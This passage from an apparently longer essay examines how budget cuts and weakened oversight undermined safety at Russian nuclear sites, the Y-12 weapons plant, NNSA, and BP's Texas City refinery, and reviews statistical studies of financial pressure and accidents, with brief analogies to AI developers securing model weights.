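Russia ended nearly all of its nuclear security cooperation with the United States in December 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Ukraine. The Americans had expected the work to continue until the start of 2018. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), they had spent more than $1 billion on it over two decades. At one site, several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors were unfinished. Another lost a $1 million project to move its guards closer and a $300,000 update to its alarm software.

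The sites were better able to manage alone than they had been a few years earlier. American teams had rated 25 of them on seven points, including training, maintenance and whether managers knew what their security cost. Between the ratings GAO reported in 2010 and the last round, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half. Many sites still had some low ratings, and some of the first donated cameras and monitors were already obsolete.

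Losing American money probably did less harm in 2014 than it would have in 1998. The American contribution was small by then, and Russia was paying its nuclear workers reasonable wages on time. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, reported improving protection at 49 buildings and 28 kilometres of fencing in 2016. Sites also had to pay up to 2% of their income into a security reserve fund, which could help with expensive repairs. Some training courses, however, appeared to struggle without American support.

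This was more an oversight shock than a funding shock. Visitors could no longer observe the Russian sites or point out weaknesses there. When GAO looked into the matter in 2018 and 2019, the latest direct observations were mostly from 2014 or earlier, and Russia refused GAO's requests for interviews.

The experts GAO consulted thought Russia had probably kept up its defences against outsiders but was unlikely to be protecting its nuclear material adequately against its own employees. Bunn and Kovchegin give examples of weaknesses that a dishonest employee might exploit. Some windows had security gratings that a person inside could open without setting off an alarm. The national two-person rule required two people to enter an area together but did not require them to stay in sight of each other.

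Foreign-funded work on Russia's old nuclear submarines also stopped after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. European countries had helped Russia dismantle 198 of them. Digges (2024), of the environmental group Bellona, wrote that Moscow had little interest in finishing the job and little money for it. Digges was especially worried about Andreeva Guba. By 2026 outsiders could hardly verify the state of the clean-up there, according to The Moscow Times' *How This Russian Nuclear Waste Dump Became an Unlikely Victim* (2026). The site's problem is now waste, which Russia may consider less urgent than bomb material.

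### Loyal workers and uncounted thefts

The known thefts were small given how badly the state treated its nuclear workers. Potter and Sokova list 18 significant cases from 1991 to 2001. Excluding a failed attempt to take 18.5 kilograms, the cases total about 22 kilograms, or about 0.004% of the 603 tons in Russia.

Loyalty and professional pride may have prevented many more thefts. Smirnov said that stealing uranium had never occurred to anyone at Luch, and that he had never taken even a bolt before 1992. The thousands of workers who went on strike over unpaid wages at least protested openly. But people may also have held back because they feared the security services or did not know how to sell uranium. And Smirnov himself, after decades of steady work, began stealing within months of prices rising sharply.

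The number of thefts is also uncertain. Potter and Sokova describe someone finding that material was missing in only two of the 18 cases. One was the theft at Andreeva Guba. In the other, inspectors visiting an institute in Sukhumi, in a breakaway region of Georgia, in 1997 could not find about 2 kilograms of uranium that had last appeared in an inventory five years earlier. Most of the other cases came to light when someone tried to sell the material, or when police or customs officers came across it. The list mainly describes how the authorities recovered the material, so some sites may have noticed a loss earlier and kept quiet. The date of the theft is unknown in 13 of the cases.

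The record therefore consists largely of people who were caught trying to sell uranium. It would not include thieves who found a real buyer or who still have the material. In 2011 a lawyer in Moldova delivered a lead-lined cylinder that was supposed to be the first of several shipments of highly enriched uranium totalling 10 kilograms, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2015). US officials believed that a smuggler still had more.

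Russian officials have given very different figures for thefts of nuclear material. In 1999 the atomic ministry's head of accounting for nuclear material referred to 52 thefts. In 2000 a deputy minister said there had been at least 23 attempts in ten years, and in 2004 the defence minister said that not a single gram had ever gone missing.

Russian nuclear sites improved their accounting too late to establish whether material had already gone missing. When staff properly weigh a site's uranium for the first time, they learn how much is there, but they cannot work out how much has been lost without a reliable earlier figure. An AI developer that began keeping access logs only after a round of layoffs would have the same trouble finding out whether anyone had copied its model weights before then.

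## The Y-12 break-in and later staff cuts at US nuclear weapons sites

Y-12, one of the best-funded nuclear sites in the United States, was neglecting its alarms while American teams were teaching Russian sites to maintain theirs. The site, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores highly enriched uranium. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012, and its guards cost an average of $88,000 a year in pay and benefits. Private contractors run the site for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

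### The night of 28 July 2012

In the early hours, an 82-year-old nun and two Army veterans, aged 57 and 63, cut their way to the building that holds the uranium. They did not get inside, but they painted slogans, hung banners, splashed blood and struck a corner of the building with small hammers. According to the appeal ruling in *United States of America v. Michael R. Walli*, published on FindLaw, they did about $8,000 of damage, and the government shut the site for 15 days to investigate.

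The ruling describes four layers of fences. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), the main official account, describes three around the building, so the court may have included one farther out. Fences only delay an intruder who can cut them, and the delay helps only if guards arrive in time.

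The sensors set off several alarms, and the guards noticed them immediately. But the guards couldn't use the fixed camera covering that stretch of fence to find the cause, because it had been broken for about six months. A feature of another device, which the inspector general did not identify, would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone. That feature was also broken, and nobody knew for how long, because staff tested only whether the device was sending a signal.

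An officer inside the building searched with a movable camera instead. NNSA's rules allowed this only if the camera was locked in position, since an intruder could see where a moving camera was pointing and avoid it. The camera showed the protesters breaking through, but the officer missed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance workers, who they said often came at night unannounced. Site managers said there was a process for telling guards about such work, and the inspector general could not reconcile the two accounts.

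Nobody sent an officer promptly, and whoever eventually did used a mobile phone instead of the encrypted radio, which recorded conversations and let other guards hear them. The officer stayed in the car to answer another call, and told investigators he noticed the protesters only when they walked up and surrendered. He did not draw a weapon, and he let them take things out of their backpacks. Guards secured the scene only after a supervisor arrived.

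The Energy Department later stressed that the uranium had further layers of protection. The protesters did not try to enter the building, so the break-in did not test those layers.

### False alarms and permanent substitutes

Some of the guards' slowness probably came from being used to false alarms. At a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Security* (2013), Representative Jim Cooper said the system gave hundreds of them a day. The inspector general mentions false alarms but gives no count. At 200 a day, guards would have had one about every seven minutes.

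Y-12 ranked its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", so repairs could wait. Pantex, a similar plant in Texas, ranked its cameras as critical. The Energy Department required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours, but NNSA's own policy set no time limit. A senior contractor official at Y-12 first said that critical repairs had to be done in five to ten days, then conceded that this was only a goal. Managers could see the repair backlog growing from a daily list of faulty equipment, but they did not assess how the faults combined to affect any one part of the site.

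Instead of repairing broken security equipment, Y-12 relied on compensatory measures, such as sending an officer to look when an alarm sounded near a broken camera. This is reasonable for a few nights, but a federal official told the inspector general that the site might never repair the equipment because of the cost, which would have made these measures permanent.

Guards can stand in for a broken camera only if they know it is broken. Y-12's guards often weren't told at the start of a shift, and found out when they tried to use the camera during an alarm. False alarms were also so frequent that most trips to investigate would find nothing. A senior NNSA security official thought the combination of broken cameras and false alarms might have made the guards complacent. At Pantex, federal officials had to approve compensatory measures, which gave someone outside the contractor a chance to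 ask when the repair would happen.

An AI developer could easily do the same thing. If the software that flags unusual downloads of model weights breaks, a manager may ask an engineer to read the logs by hand. Six months later the engineer may have stopped reading them carefully, while the company's records still list the control as covered.

### Split contracts and trust in the contractor

Babcock & Wilcox ran Y-12 and maintained its cameras and alarms, while WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract with NNSA. The guards therefore depended on equipment they could not order anyone to fix.

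The two companies also disagreed about an $85 million security upgrade programme. WSI raised many concerns about the new equipment and recommended delaying some of it. A joint working group found problems that it considered significant for security. The project manager, who worked for Babcock & Wilcox, classed many of them as enhancements for later. After the break-in, the manager could not say exactly how many the company had dealt with.

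NNSA could have settled such disputes, but it had adopted a system called contractor assurance, in which the contractor assesses its own performance and federal staff are supposed to check those assessments and concentrate their own inspections on the highest risks. The system was meant to save effort without leaving the contractor unsupervised, but NNSA staff came to describe their role as "eyes on, hands off". Officials at Y-12 knew about the broken equipment but believed they could not make the contractor repair it while a compensatory measure was in place. One said they had been told not to report on how contractors did their work.

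Brigadier General Sandra Finan, who reviewed NNSA's security organisation after the break-in, told the committee that contractors chose the scenarios used to test their own security. NNSA's local office based its quarterly reports on the contractor's self-assessments, and headquarters based its ratings on those reports, so the favourable documents all relied on the contractor's own account. According to Cooper, Babcock & Wilcox received an excellent security rating and its full $51 million incentive fee in 2011.

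Government investigators had already warned in classified reports in 2010 that Y-12 had broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards, according to a news report excerpted in SEJ's *Security Lapses at Nuclear Complex Identified 2 Years Before Break-In*. After the break-in, NNSA pointed to a May 2012 review that had found a high probability of detecting intruders. The department later told Congress that this review was an unapproved memo on a few narrow issues and that it had reprimanded the writer. The memo was right about detection, since the alarms did detect the protesters.

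Contractor assurance cannot fully explain Y-12's problems. Major General Donald Alston, one of three outside experts who reviewed the department's nuclear security, noted that other sites had performed satisfactorily under the same hands-off approach. The approach probably did more to prolong the problems at Y-12 than to cause them.

### What money explains

Contractor officials told the inspector general that tight federal funding had weakened security. In December 2011 NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget. WSI ended nightly interior patrols, reduced the number of roving patrols and planned to cut 70 staff. It dropped the planned staff cuts after the break-in. NNSA headquarters said the savings were possible mainly because of changes to the site and better technology, but the technology was not working, which weakened that argument.

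NNSA had also abandoned an extra barrier around the uranium building before finishing construction in 2008. Some officials blamed the budget, while another said the building was strong enough without the barrier. It would at least have slowed the protesters down.

Maintenance is the clearest case of a shortage. Y-12 was spending heavily on new security equipment but did not hire more maintenance workers for the upgrade. The same workers had to install the new systems and repair the old equipment, so the backlog grew and Y-12 lacked the staff time to keep its existing cameras running.

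The cost of the repairs suggests that the total budget was not the main obstacle. NNSA put the cost of immediate repairs in the 2012 budget year at about $13.7 million, roughly 9% of Y-12's planned security spending. It paid $10.7 million from the site's existing security funds and the rest from overheads. Managers evidently found the money once the repairs became urgent, although they may have had to postpone other work.

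The cuts also can't explain all of the failures, because investigators had reported broken cameras and poor maintenance in 2010, before NNSA told the site to plan for cuts. Fewer patrols may have made a guard less likely to come across the protesters. But looking out of a window, using the radio and telling the next shift which cameras were broken would have cost almost nothing.

### The repairs and whether they lasted

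Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within a day of the break-in and started repairs. One repaired camera failed again within days. By February 2013 the department had replaced all the cameras, added coils of razor wire and upgraded the central alarm station.

Kirk Garland, the first officer to reach the protesters, had 30 years of experience at nuclear weapons sites and lost his job within two weeks. The inspector general found that he had looked away from the protesters when he should have been covering his supervisor, but the nun among them, Megan Rice, said he never took his eyes off them, according to *Guard Scapegoated in Y-12 Security Debacle* by the watchdog group POGO. More senior people fared better. The department removed three security officials at headquarters and two federal officials at Y-12 from their positions but had not fired any of them by the February hearing. Two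 top executives at Babcock & Wilcox's Y-12 company retired (Huotari 2012, *Kohlhorst, Klemm retire from Y-12; new manager starts*).

NNSA ended the separate guard contract and put the guards under the company that ran the site. It also chose a new company to replace Babcock & Wilcox, whose contract was about to expire anyway. Babcock & Wilcox lost all of the fee tied to security but still received nearly 60% of its total award fee for 2012.

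These changes did not immediately improve discipline. Before a follow-up inspection, someone emailed guard managers a security knowledge test for comment. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that October that an inspector had found a copy in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before officers were due to take the test. The email had not given detailed instructions for keeping the test secret, according to the office's *Special Report*, so this may have been carelessness rather than cheating.

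Later findings were mixed. In 2014 GAO reported that NNSA had twice reorganised its headquarters security office without first writing the long-term plan that its own task force had made a priority. Another inspector general's report found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades but the systems still needed extensive re-engineering, according to POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*. The trade publication Exchange Monitor listed further lapses at the site, including two misplaced pellets of highly enriched uranium and a security portal that someone had closed without setting the alarm. A National Academies panel that visited three NNSA sites in 2017 found that lines of authority had become clearer, partly because the managers of the local federal offices now reported directly to the head of NNSA.

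The department had a history of failing to sustain such reforms. A 2005 review of its security made about 111 recommendations, and the department kept a chart grading its progress on them. Alston disputed several of the grades after seeing conditions in 2012. Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman told Congress he learned of the review only after the break-in.

### The dismissals of February 2025

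By 2024 NNSA had about 1,800 federal staff overseeing more than 55,000 contractor employees, according to GAO. FedManager's *NNSA Must Budget for More Staff* reports that the agency's planned budgets funded about 200 fewer posts than a 2020 study found it needed. Contractors employ most of the people who operate the sites, so losing federal staff mainly weakens oversight.

On 13 February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed many of NNSA's probationary employees as part of a wider effort to shrink the government. These were mostly recent hires, but the category also included experienced staff who had just become supervisors. Accounts of the number differ widely:

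| Source | Staff dismissed |
| --- | --- |
| Energy Department spokesperson | Fewer than 50 |
| NNSA's letter to Senator Edward Markey | 177, of whom 150 got their jobs back |
| CNN's sources | More than 300 |
| Officials who spoke to the Associated Press | Up to 350 |

NNSA's letter (2025) is the most detailed account, although the agency had a reason to play the episode down. According to the letter, NNSA had about 300 probationary employees in late January, so the higher figures may include everyone at risk. The department's figure fits the 27 people who stayed dismissed better than the number who received notices. The department told CNN (2025) that those dismissed had mainly administrative and clerical jobs. This is broadly true of the 27, although they included two engineers and a programme manager.

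NNSA began reversing the dismissals the next day. The Hill's *Trump administration reverses nuclear agency firings* reported that the agency had trouble reaching people because in many cases it lacked their personal contact details. CBS News' *Trump administration fires and then tries to rehire nuclear weapons workers* reported that some had already lost access to their work email. An employer that closes accounts immediately but may need to rehire people needs another way to contact them.

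NNSA said it had evaluated each post for "immediate" effects on national security and public safety. The reversal of 150 of the 177 dismissals suggests that the first evaluation was poor. A test for immediate effects would also miss slower damage. For example, if nobody presses a contractor to repair a camera, the lapse may cause no harm for months.

Resignations may have mattered more. By 20 February, 153 employees had asked to join a government-wide scheme that paid people to leave. NNSA had excluded 503 posts from the scheme, including those of 374 agents who transport nuclear weapons and materials, 122 nuclear engineers and managers in the naval reactor programme, and seven emergency team leaders. For everyone else, it could refuse a request only by exempting the whole category of job, so it had no simple way to keep someone who was the only expert on a particular system. If all 153 left,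 NNSA would lose about 180 people in total, or a tenth of its federal staff. It called the risks from the cuts so far "manageable" but warned that further cuts could have wider effects.

### The October furloughs

The government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 caused a larger but temporary loss of staff. On 20 October NNSA sent about 1,400 federal employees home, its first furlough since its creation in 2000. Nearly 400 stayed to protect property and human life, according to Natter's *US Nuclear Bomb Agency Furloughs 1,400 Workers Amid Shutdown* (2025). Salem's *NNSA furloughs 80% of workforce, focus on keeping Pantex and Y-12 open* (2025) gave the number as 375. Those who stayed worked without pay, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA furloughs 1,400 employees, pays contractors until end of month* (2025).

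NNSA had enough money to pay its contractors until the end of October and its weapons transport office until October 27. Y-12 and Pantex were due to run out of money first, so officials concentrated on keeping them open. Operations could therefore continue while about four-fifths of the federal staff overseeing the contractors were furloughed. Some lawmakers asked why the administration had not classed these employees as essential, and Senator Catherine Cortez Masto accused it of using them to put pressure on senators, according to Bloomberg Government's *Political Blame Game Erupts Over Furlough of Nuclear Employees* (2025).

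A few weeks without most overseers may do little harm if contractors keep up their routines, but fewer people would notice if they didn't. At Y-12, the fixed camera had been broken for six months before the protesters arrived, even though the federal office on site was fully staffed.

GAO has since examined staff losses in another part of the Energy Department, the office that cleans up nuclear waste. Its staff fell from 1,272 to 856 between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, leaving 45% of the posts it needed vacant, according to the American Nuclear Society's summary of the 2026 report. Officials were especially concerned about 59 vacancies in jobs important for safety, and said overwork could burn out the remaining staff. But they told GAO the vacancies had not yet stopped any work, The Spokesman-Review reported.

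These findings do not cover NNSA. The clean-up office was short of staff before 2025, and in 2024 GAO linked the shortage to delays, cost overruns and workplace accidents. To cope with the latest losses, the office has transferred some tasks to the contractors at its sites, so fewer federal employees are overseeing contractors that are doing more work.

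## Budget cuts before the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion. Neglect of instruments, which had also occurred at Y-12, contributed to the explosion. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The board's investigators obtained budgets, staffing reviews and internal emails, which let them trace the effects of cuts over more than a decade.

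### The overfilled tower

That morning, after a month of maintenance, operators were restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol. In 1996 Amoco, which then owned the refinery, had calculated that incidents were ten times as likely during a startup as during normal operation.

The operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom, so it could not show how far the liquid had risen above it. The gauge was also calibrated for the wrong liquid density, which made the level appear to fall as the liquid warmed up.

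| Time | Level on the gauge | Actual level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11:16 | 8.7 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 13:04 | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

A separate high-level alarm did not sound because its worn parts had jammed. The sight glass, which was meant to let operators check the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for several years.

At 13:14 the liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower. Its weight raised the pressure lower down the pipe and forced open three safety valves, which sent about 52,000 gallons towards a drum with a tall vent stack. The stack was open to the air, so liquid shot out of the top and evaporated into a flammable cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. A modern system would have caught the liquid in a large enough drum and burned off the gas in a flare.

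All the dead were contractors in or near office trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum. They were working on projects unrelated to the startup. BP required a hazard analysis for any trailer within 350 feet of a process unit. The team that reviewed the first trailer had no training in this analysis and attached a drawing of the trailer's interior in its place. BP then put nine more trailers in the same area without any review.

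### Where the money went

BP took over the refinery in 1999 through its merger with Amoco. That year BP's chief executive told business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. One refinery manager thought this cut was unsafe after years of earlier ones and refused to make all of it. Texas City came close to the target within a year, cutting its fixed costs (those that do not vary with output, such as pay, training and routine maintenance) by 23% after inflation.

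| Period | Item | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992–1999 | Fixed costs | 52% |
| 1992–1999 | Total maintenance spending | 41% |
| 1992–2000 | Capital spending | 84% |
| 1998–1999 | Capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance | 45% |
| 1998–2004 | Training department's budget | 50% |

Amoco was responsible for much of the reduction. If BP calculated the 52% and 23% figures in the same way, fixed costs had already fallen by more than a third before the merger.

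In 2002 a new site director found the refinery's equipment "in complete decline" and commissioned a study, which recommended spending $235 million more on maintenance. Most of this was for tanks, docks and utilities, and BP never did the further study needed to determine what the process units required. A second internal analysis that year, more than two years before the explosion, concluded that the refinery's problems were "clearly linked to the reduction in maintenance spending over the last decade".

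Maintenance spending did rise by 33% in 2003–04, but a significant part of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. An industry comparison then found that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, and managers set a goal of cutting it by 25%. This looks like the capability trap described earlier. A refinery that keeps repairing breakdowns can spend more than its rivals while neglecting upkeep, and a comparison of total spending makes it look wasteful.

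In late 2004 BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut, this time in the 2005 capital budget. The head of the Texas City site argued that this was too deep and got less than half of it restored. The refinery had just made a profit of more than $1 billion, the highest of any BP refinery, so BP was not cutting for lack of money. The 2005 cut probably did little to cause the explosion, which happened less than three months into the year, and most of the faults were much older.

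The training department that served BP's sites in the area shrank from 28 people to eight between 1998 and 2004, and it replaced much of its classroom teaching with computer lessons. These could teach operators which alarm belonged to which piece of equipment, but were less useful for teaching them what to do when several readings made no sense together. From 2000, the trainers pressed for simulators so that operators could practise handling emergencies, but managers objected to the cost. After the explosion, the head of training wrote that the money the accident would cost BP could have bought several simulators for every unit.

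### How the second operator disappeared

Until 1999, one control-room operator ran the unit that later exploded and another ran a neighbouring unit. During that year's cuts, managers merged the two jobs. The refinery's rules required a safety review of such changes, and the reviewers recommended adding an operator for critical stages of startups and shutdowns.

In 2001 BP gave the remaining operator a third unit. The reviewers again said that planned startups needed two operators, but managers did not apply this to the section containing the tower. BP had calculated that running all three units under normal conditions took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, which left an hour and a half for everything else, including a startup. In November 2004 an experienced supervisor warned managers that the three units needed two operators, particularly when something went wrong.

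By then the refinery was depending more on its operators. In July 2004 Texas City's managers had told BP's head of refining that they would save capital by relying more on people and less on new equipment. They acknowledged that staff would have to work within a "shrinking margin for human error".

On 23 March one operator was responsible for all three units and the startup. It was his 29th consecutive day of 12-hour shifts, and he had been sleeping five to six hours a night. The supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 because of a family emergency, and nobody with similar experience took over.

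A second operator would have seen the same false level reading, but might have had time to compare the flows in and out of the tower. The control system showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering and 4,100 leaving. Almost nothing was actually leaving, but even the displayed flows implied a gain of about 28,000 gallons an hour, enough to fill more than half the tower in three hours. However, the flows appeared on separate screens, and BP had not taught its operators how to do this calculation, so a second operator with the same training might also have missed the problem.

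The refinery had people who could have helped. The lead operator that day had more than nine years of experience, mostly in control rooms, but was organising contractors and training two newcomers. Two technicians who knew the unit were working on another one nearby. Managers had saved a salary by abolishing the permanent post, but safe staffing then depended on someone arranging extra help for each startup, and nobody did so for this one.

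### Why the injury rate looked good

BP judged safety at Texas City mainly by the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers each year. This lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, mostly from ordinary accidents such as falls. A refinery can lower its injury rate by preventing many of these accidents with handrails and seat belts, even while the alarm on a tower remains broken.

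In July 2004 the site reported its best injury rate ever. Three workers died there that year, two of them from burns caused by hot water and steam, and a ruptured pipe started a fire that caused $30 million in damage. BP counted a death the same as any other recordable injury when it calculated the rate. The number of incidents in which material escaped from its equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

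Staff bonuses reinforced the emphasis on injuries. Cost targets accounted for half the bonus and safety for a tenth, and in 2003–04 the injury rate was the only safety measure. Until 2003 the formula had also counted whether staff completed process safety tasks, which are meant to prevent fires, explosions and chemical releases. The completion rate for these tasks fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager noted that the decline had followed the change to the bonus.

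According to BP's vice president for health and safety in refining, executives considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved.

The federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, also paid too little attention to process safety. It concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, and before the explosion it had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998. Afterwards it found 301 serious and wilful violations and fined BP $21 million, the agency's largest fine up to then.

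An AI developer could make the same mistake by tracking how many employees click on fake phishing emails. A falling number would suggest that employees were getting better at spotting phishing, but would not show whether anyone was still reviewing who had access to the model weights.

### What managers had been told

Managers had plenty of contrary evidence. In 2003 BP's auditors described the condition of the refinery's equipment as poor. They also criticised a "checkbook mentality", in which managers spent whatever money they had instead of asking for enough to deal with known risks. In November 2004 the site's leaders showed supervisors photographs of the 23 workers killed there since 1974, along with a slide that read "Texas City is not a safe place to work".

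They also hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, which surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. Its January 2005 report described an exceptional fear of catastrophe. Employees named production pressure, lack of time and understaffing as the main causes of accidents, and thought managers worried too much about seat belts. The site's leaders accepted the findings and presented them to two BP vice presidents the following month.

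The site's safety plan, dated 15 March 2005, warned that the refinery would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months. Two days later, and six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

The site's leaders responded to the warnings mostly by trying to change how workers behaved. Under an expanded programme in 2004, employees reported 48,000 observations of people at work, but these did not usually cover the condition of equipment or managers' decisions. Some bad news also did not reach senior management. A report to BP's chief executive on refining and marketing in 2004 described "real advancements" in safety and left out the three deaths at Texas City.

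### The Baker panel and reviews of cuts

In August 2005 the Board urged BP to have independent experts examine safety at all five of its US refineries. BP appointed an 11-member panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker. The panel let BP comment on the factual accuracy of its report but took sole responsibility for the contents (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

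The panel found serious process safety problems at all five refineries, including staff and managers who tolerated dangerous departures from the rules. BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable, according to the findings quoted by Izundu. At Texas City, operators and maintenance workers had averaged 27% overtime over four years, which the panel considered a sign of understaffing. Nine managers had run the refinery since 1997.

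BP said it would implement the panel's recommendations, Reliable Plant reported. One recommendation was for BP's board to report publicly on progress, according to Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel*. Industry groups later developed measures of process safety to use alongside injury rates.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also wanted companies to assess the safety effects of mergers, reorganisations, staffing cuts and budget cuts before making them. OSHA's rules required such reviews for changes to equipment and procedures but not for organisational changes, and the Board argued for extending the rules to cover these. A 2002 survey had found that only 44% of US chemical companies included organisational changes in their reviews.

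The Board thought the explosion would have been less likely if BP had formally reviewed all its changes. That is plausible for the budget cuts, which nobody at Texas City formally reviewed. But BP did review the merging of the control-room posts, and the reviewers twice identified the danger. A formal review of staffing changes can help only if someone has to act on its findings before the change goes ahead.

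### How far the cuts explain the explosion

BP's investigators published their final report in December 2005, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006). BP emphasised that the explosion would not have happened if staff had followed the startup procedure. This is probably true, because the procedure required operators to keep the liquid level in the tower much lower and to let liquid flow out.

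But staff had been departing from the procedure for years. The Board examined computer records of the unit's last 19 startups, including the fatal one, and found that operators had filled the tower above the range of its gauge in 15 of them. They did this because too little liquid could damage a furnace. Managers could have checked these records but did not, and nobody had switched on the software feature meant to tell them when operating limits were breached. After years of high levels without a disaster, operators had come to see them as normal, much as NASA's engineers had with the damaged seals on the space shuttle.

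Some of the equipment faults were also older than BP's cuts. The vent system's design dated from the 1950s and was still in use partly because keeping it saved money. Amoco's policy was to phase out such systems, but in 1993 it decided against a $400 million project that would have replaced all the refinery's stacks of this kind. In 1997 it replaced this unit's drum and stack with similar equipment instead of connecting the unit to a flare. In 2002 engineers designing a flare for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make its pipe large enough to serve this unit too. The refinery's manager chose the smaller pipe, which saved $150,000.

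Budget cuts explain other failures less well. BP put the trailers near the unit mainly for convenience, and could have moved their occupants elsewhere during the startup at little cost. The day before the explosion, a supervisor told technicians to stop testing alarms because there was no time, then signed a form saying the tests were complete. Earlier staffing cuts may have added to the time pressure, but the supervisor could still have recorded that the tests were unfinished.

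The Board concluded that cost-cutting by Amoco and then BP had left the refinery "vulnerable to a catastrophe". The evidence supports this conclusion better than the claim that the cuts alone caused the explosion. The Board's detailed evidence came from a refinery that had already exploded, so it could not show how often similar cuts elsewhere had ended without a disaster. The Baker panel found similar weaknesses at BP's other US refineries, which suggests that the budget at Texas City was only part of the problem, although BP had pressed for cuts elsewhere too.

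In December 2005, nine months after the explosion, a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled during a startup and flames shot out of two furnaces. As at Texas City, the level gauge had failed, although BP had recently installed it.

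## Statistical studies of financial pressure and safety

Accident reports like those on Texas City cannot show how often budget cuts lead to disaster, because officials seldom investigate a refinery that makes cuts and has no accident.

Suppose investigators examine six refinery explosions and find deep maintenance cuts before four of them. Refineries that made such cuts were twice as likely to explode if 100 refineries made them and 100 did not, but only half as likely if 400 made them and 100 did not. The six reports alone can't distinguish between these cases. Almost any large organisation also has a memo complaining about its budget, but people usually look for it only after an accident.

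Statistical studies avoid this problem by including organisations that had no accident. They still have to separate the effect of financial pressure from other factors that accompany it. Bad managers may both lose money and neglect safety, and an accident can itself cause a financial loss.

### Airline profits and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the finances of 35 large US passenger airlines with their accident records from 1957 to 1986. The main financial measure was the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. Rose related each airline's accidents to its margin in the previous year, allowing for the number and length of its flights, its experience, its foreign and Alaskan routes, and industry-wide changes in safety.

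A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical variation in the data, was associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents. At early-1980s rates, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The effect is modest, and this basic estimate narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

Rose used the previous year's profits, which reduced the risk of treating losses caused by an accident as a cause of it. Rose also compared each airline with its own long-run average, which removes the effect of lasting differences between airlines, such as consistently good management. The estimated link between profits and safety then became stronger and more precise, which supports the view that falling profits made airlines less safe. However, a new management team that damaged both profits and safety could produce the same pattern.

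The effect seemed to come mainly from smaller airlines. Rose compared each airline with its own average and found that a 10-point fall in margin was associated with about a third more accidents at airlines with fewer than 75,000 flights a year. The largest airlines showed no clear effect, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or because regulators watched them more closely.

A later study complicates this. Brigham Young University reports that its researcher Madsen examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. One possible reason is that managers just short of a profit target have the most to gain from cutting costs. If so, mild financial pressure could be more dangerous than severe pressure.

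### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched a US government injury survey to company accounts, using 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces between 2002 and 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points, a typical variation, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day.

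These estimates compare each workplace with itself over time and allow for trends in its industry and state. Debt in later years did not predict earlier injuries, which is some evidence that the injuries were not causing the debt. But a link between injuries and cash disappeared once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself.

They then looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, they compared affected workplaces with similar workplaces at companies affected less or not at all. The last column gives the estimated effect of a typical change in yearly cash flow, about 15% of a company's assets.

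| Event | Companies affected | Change in injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with profits abroad gained cash | 8.7% fewer |
| Credit freeze, 2007–08 | Those with large debts falling due lost cash | 11.9% more |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil producers gained cash for their other businesses when prices rose | 8.4% fewer |

The tax holiday is the most convincing case, because injury rates in the two groups had moved together beforehand. The rates had not moved together before the credit freeze, and the oil comparison covered only 150 affected workplaces belonging to 19 companies. Cohn and Wardlaw also had to estimate how much cash each event provided or removed. Still, a different flaw would have to distort each comparison in the same direction to explain all three results.

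Pressure from lenders seems to have a similar effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety worsened when lenders intervened after a company broke the terms of a loan.

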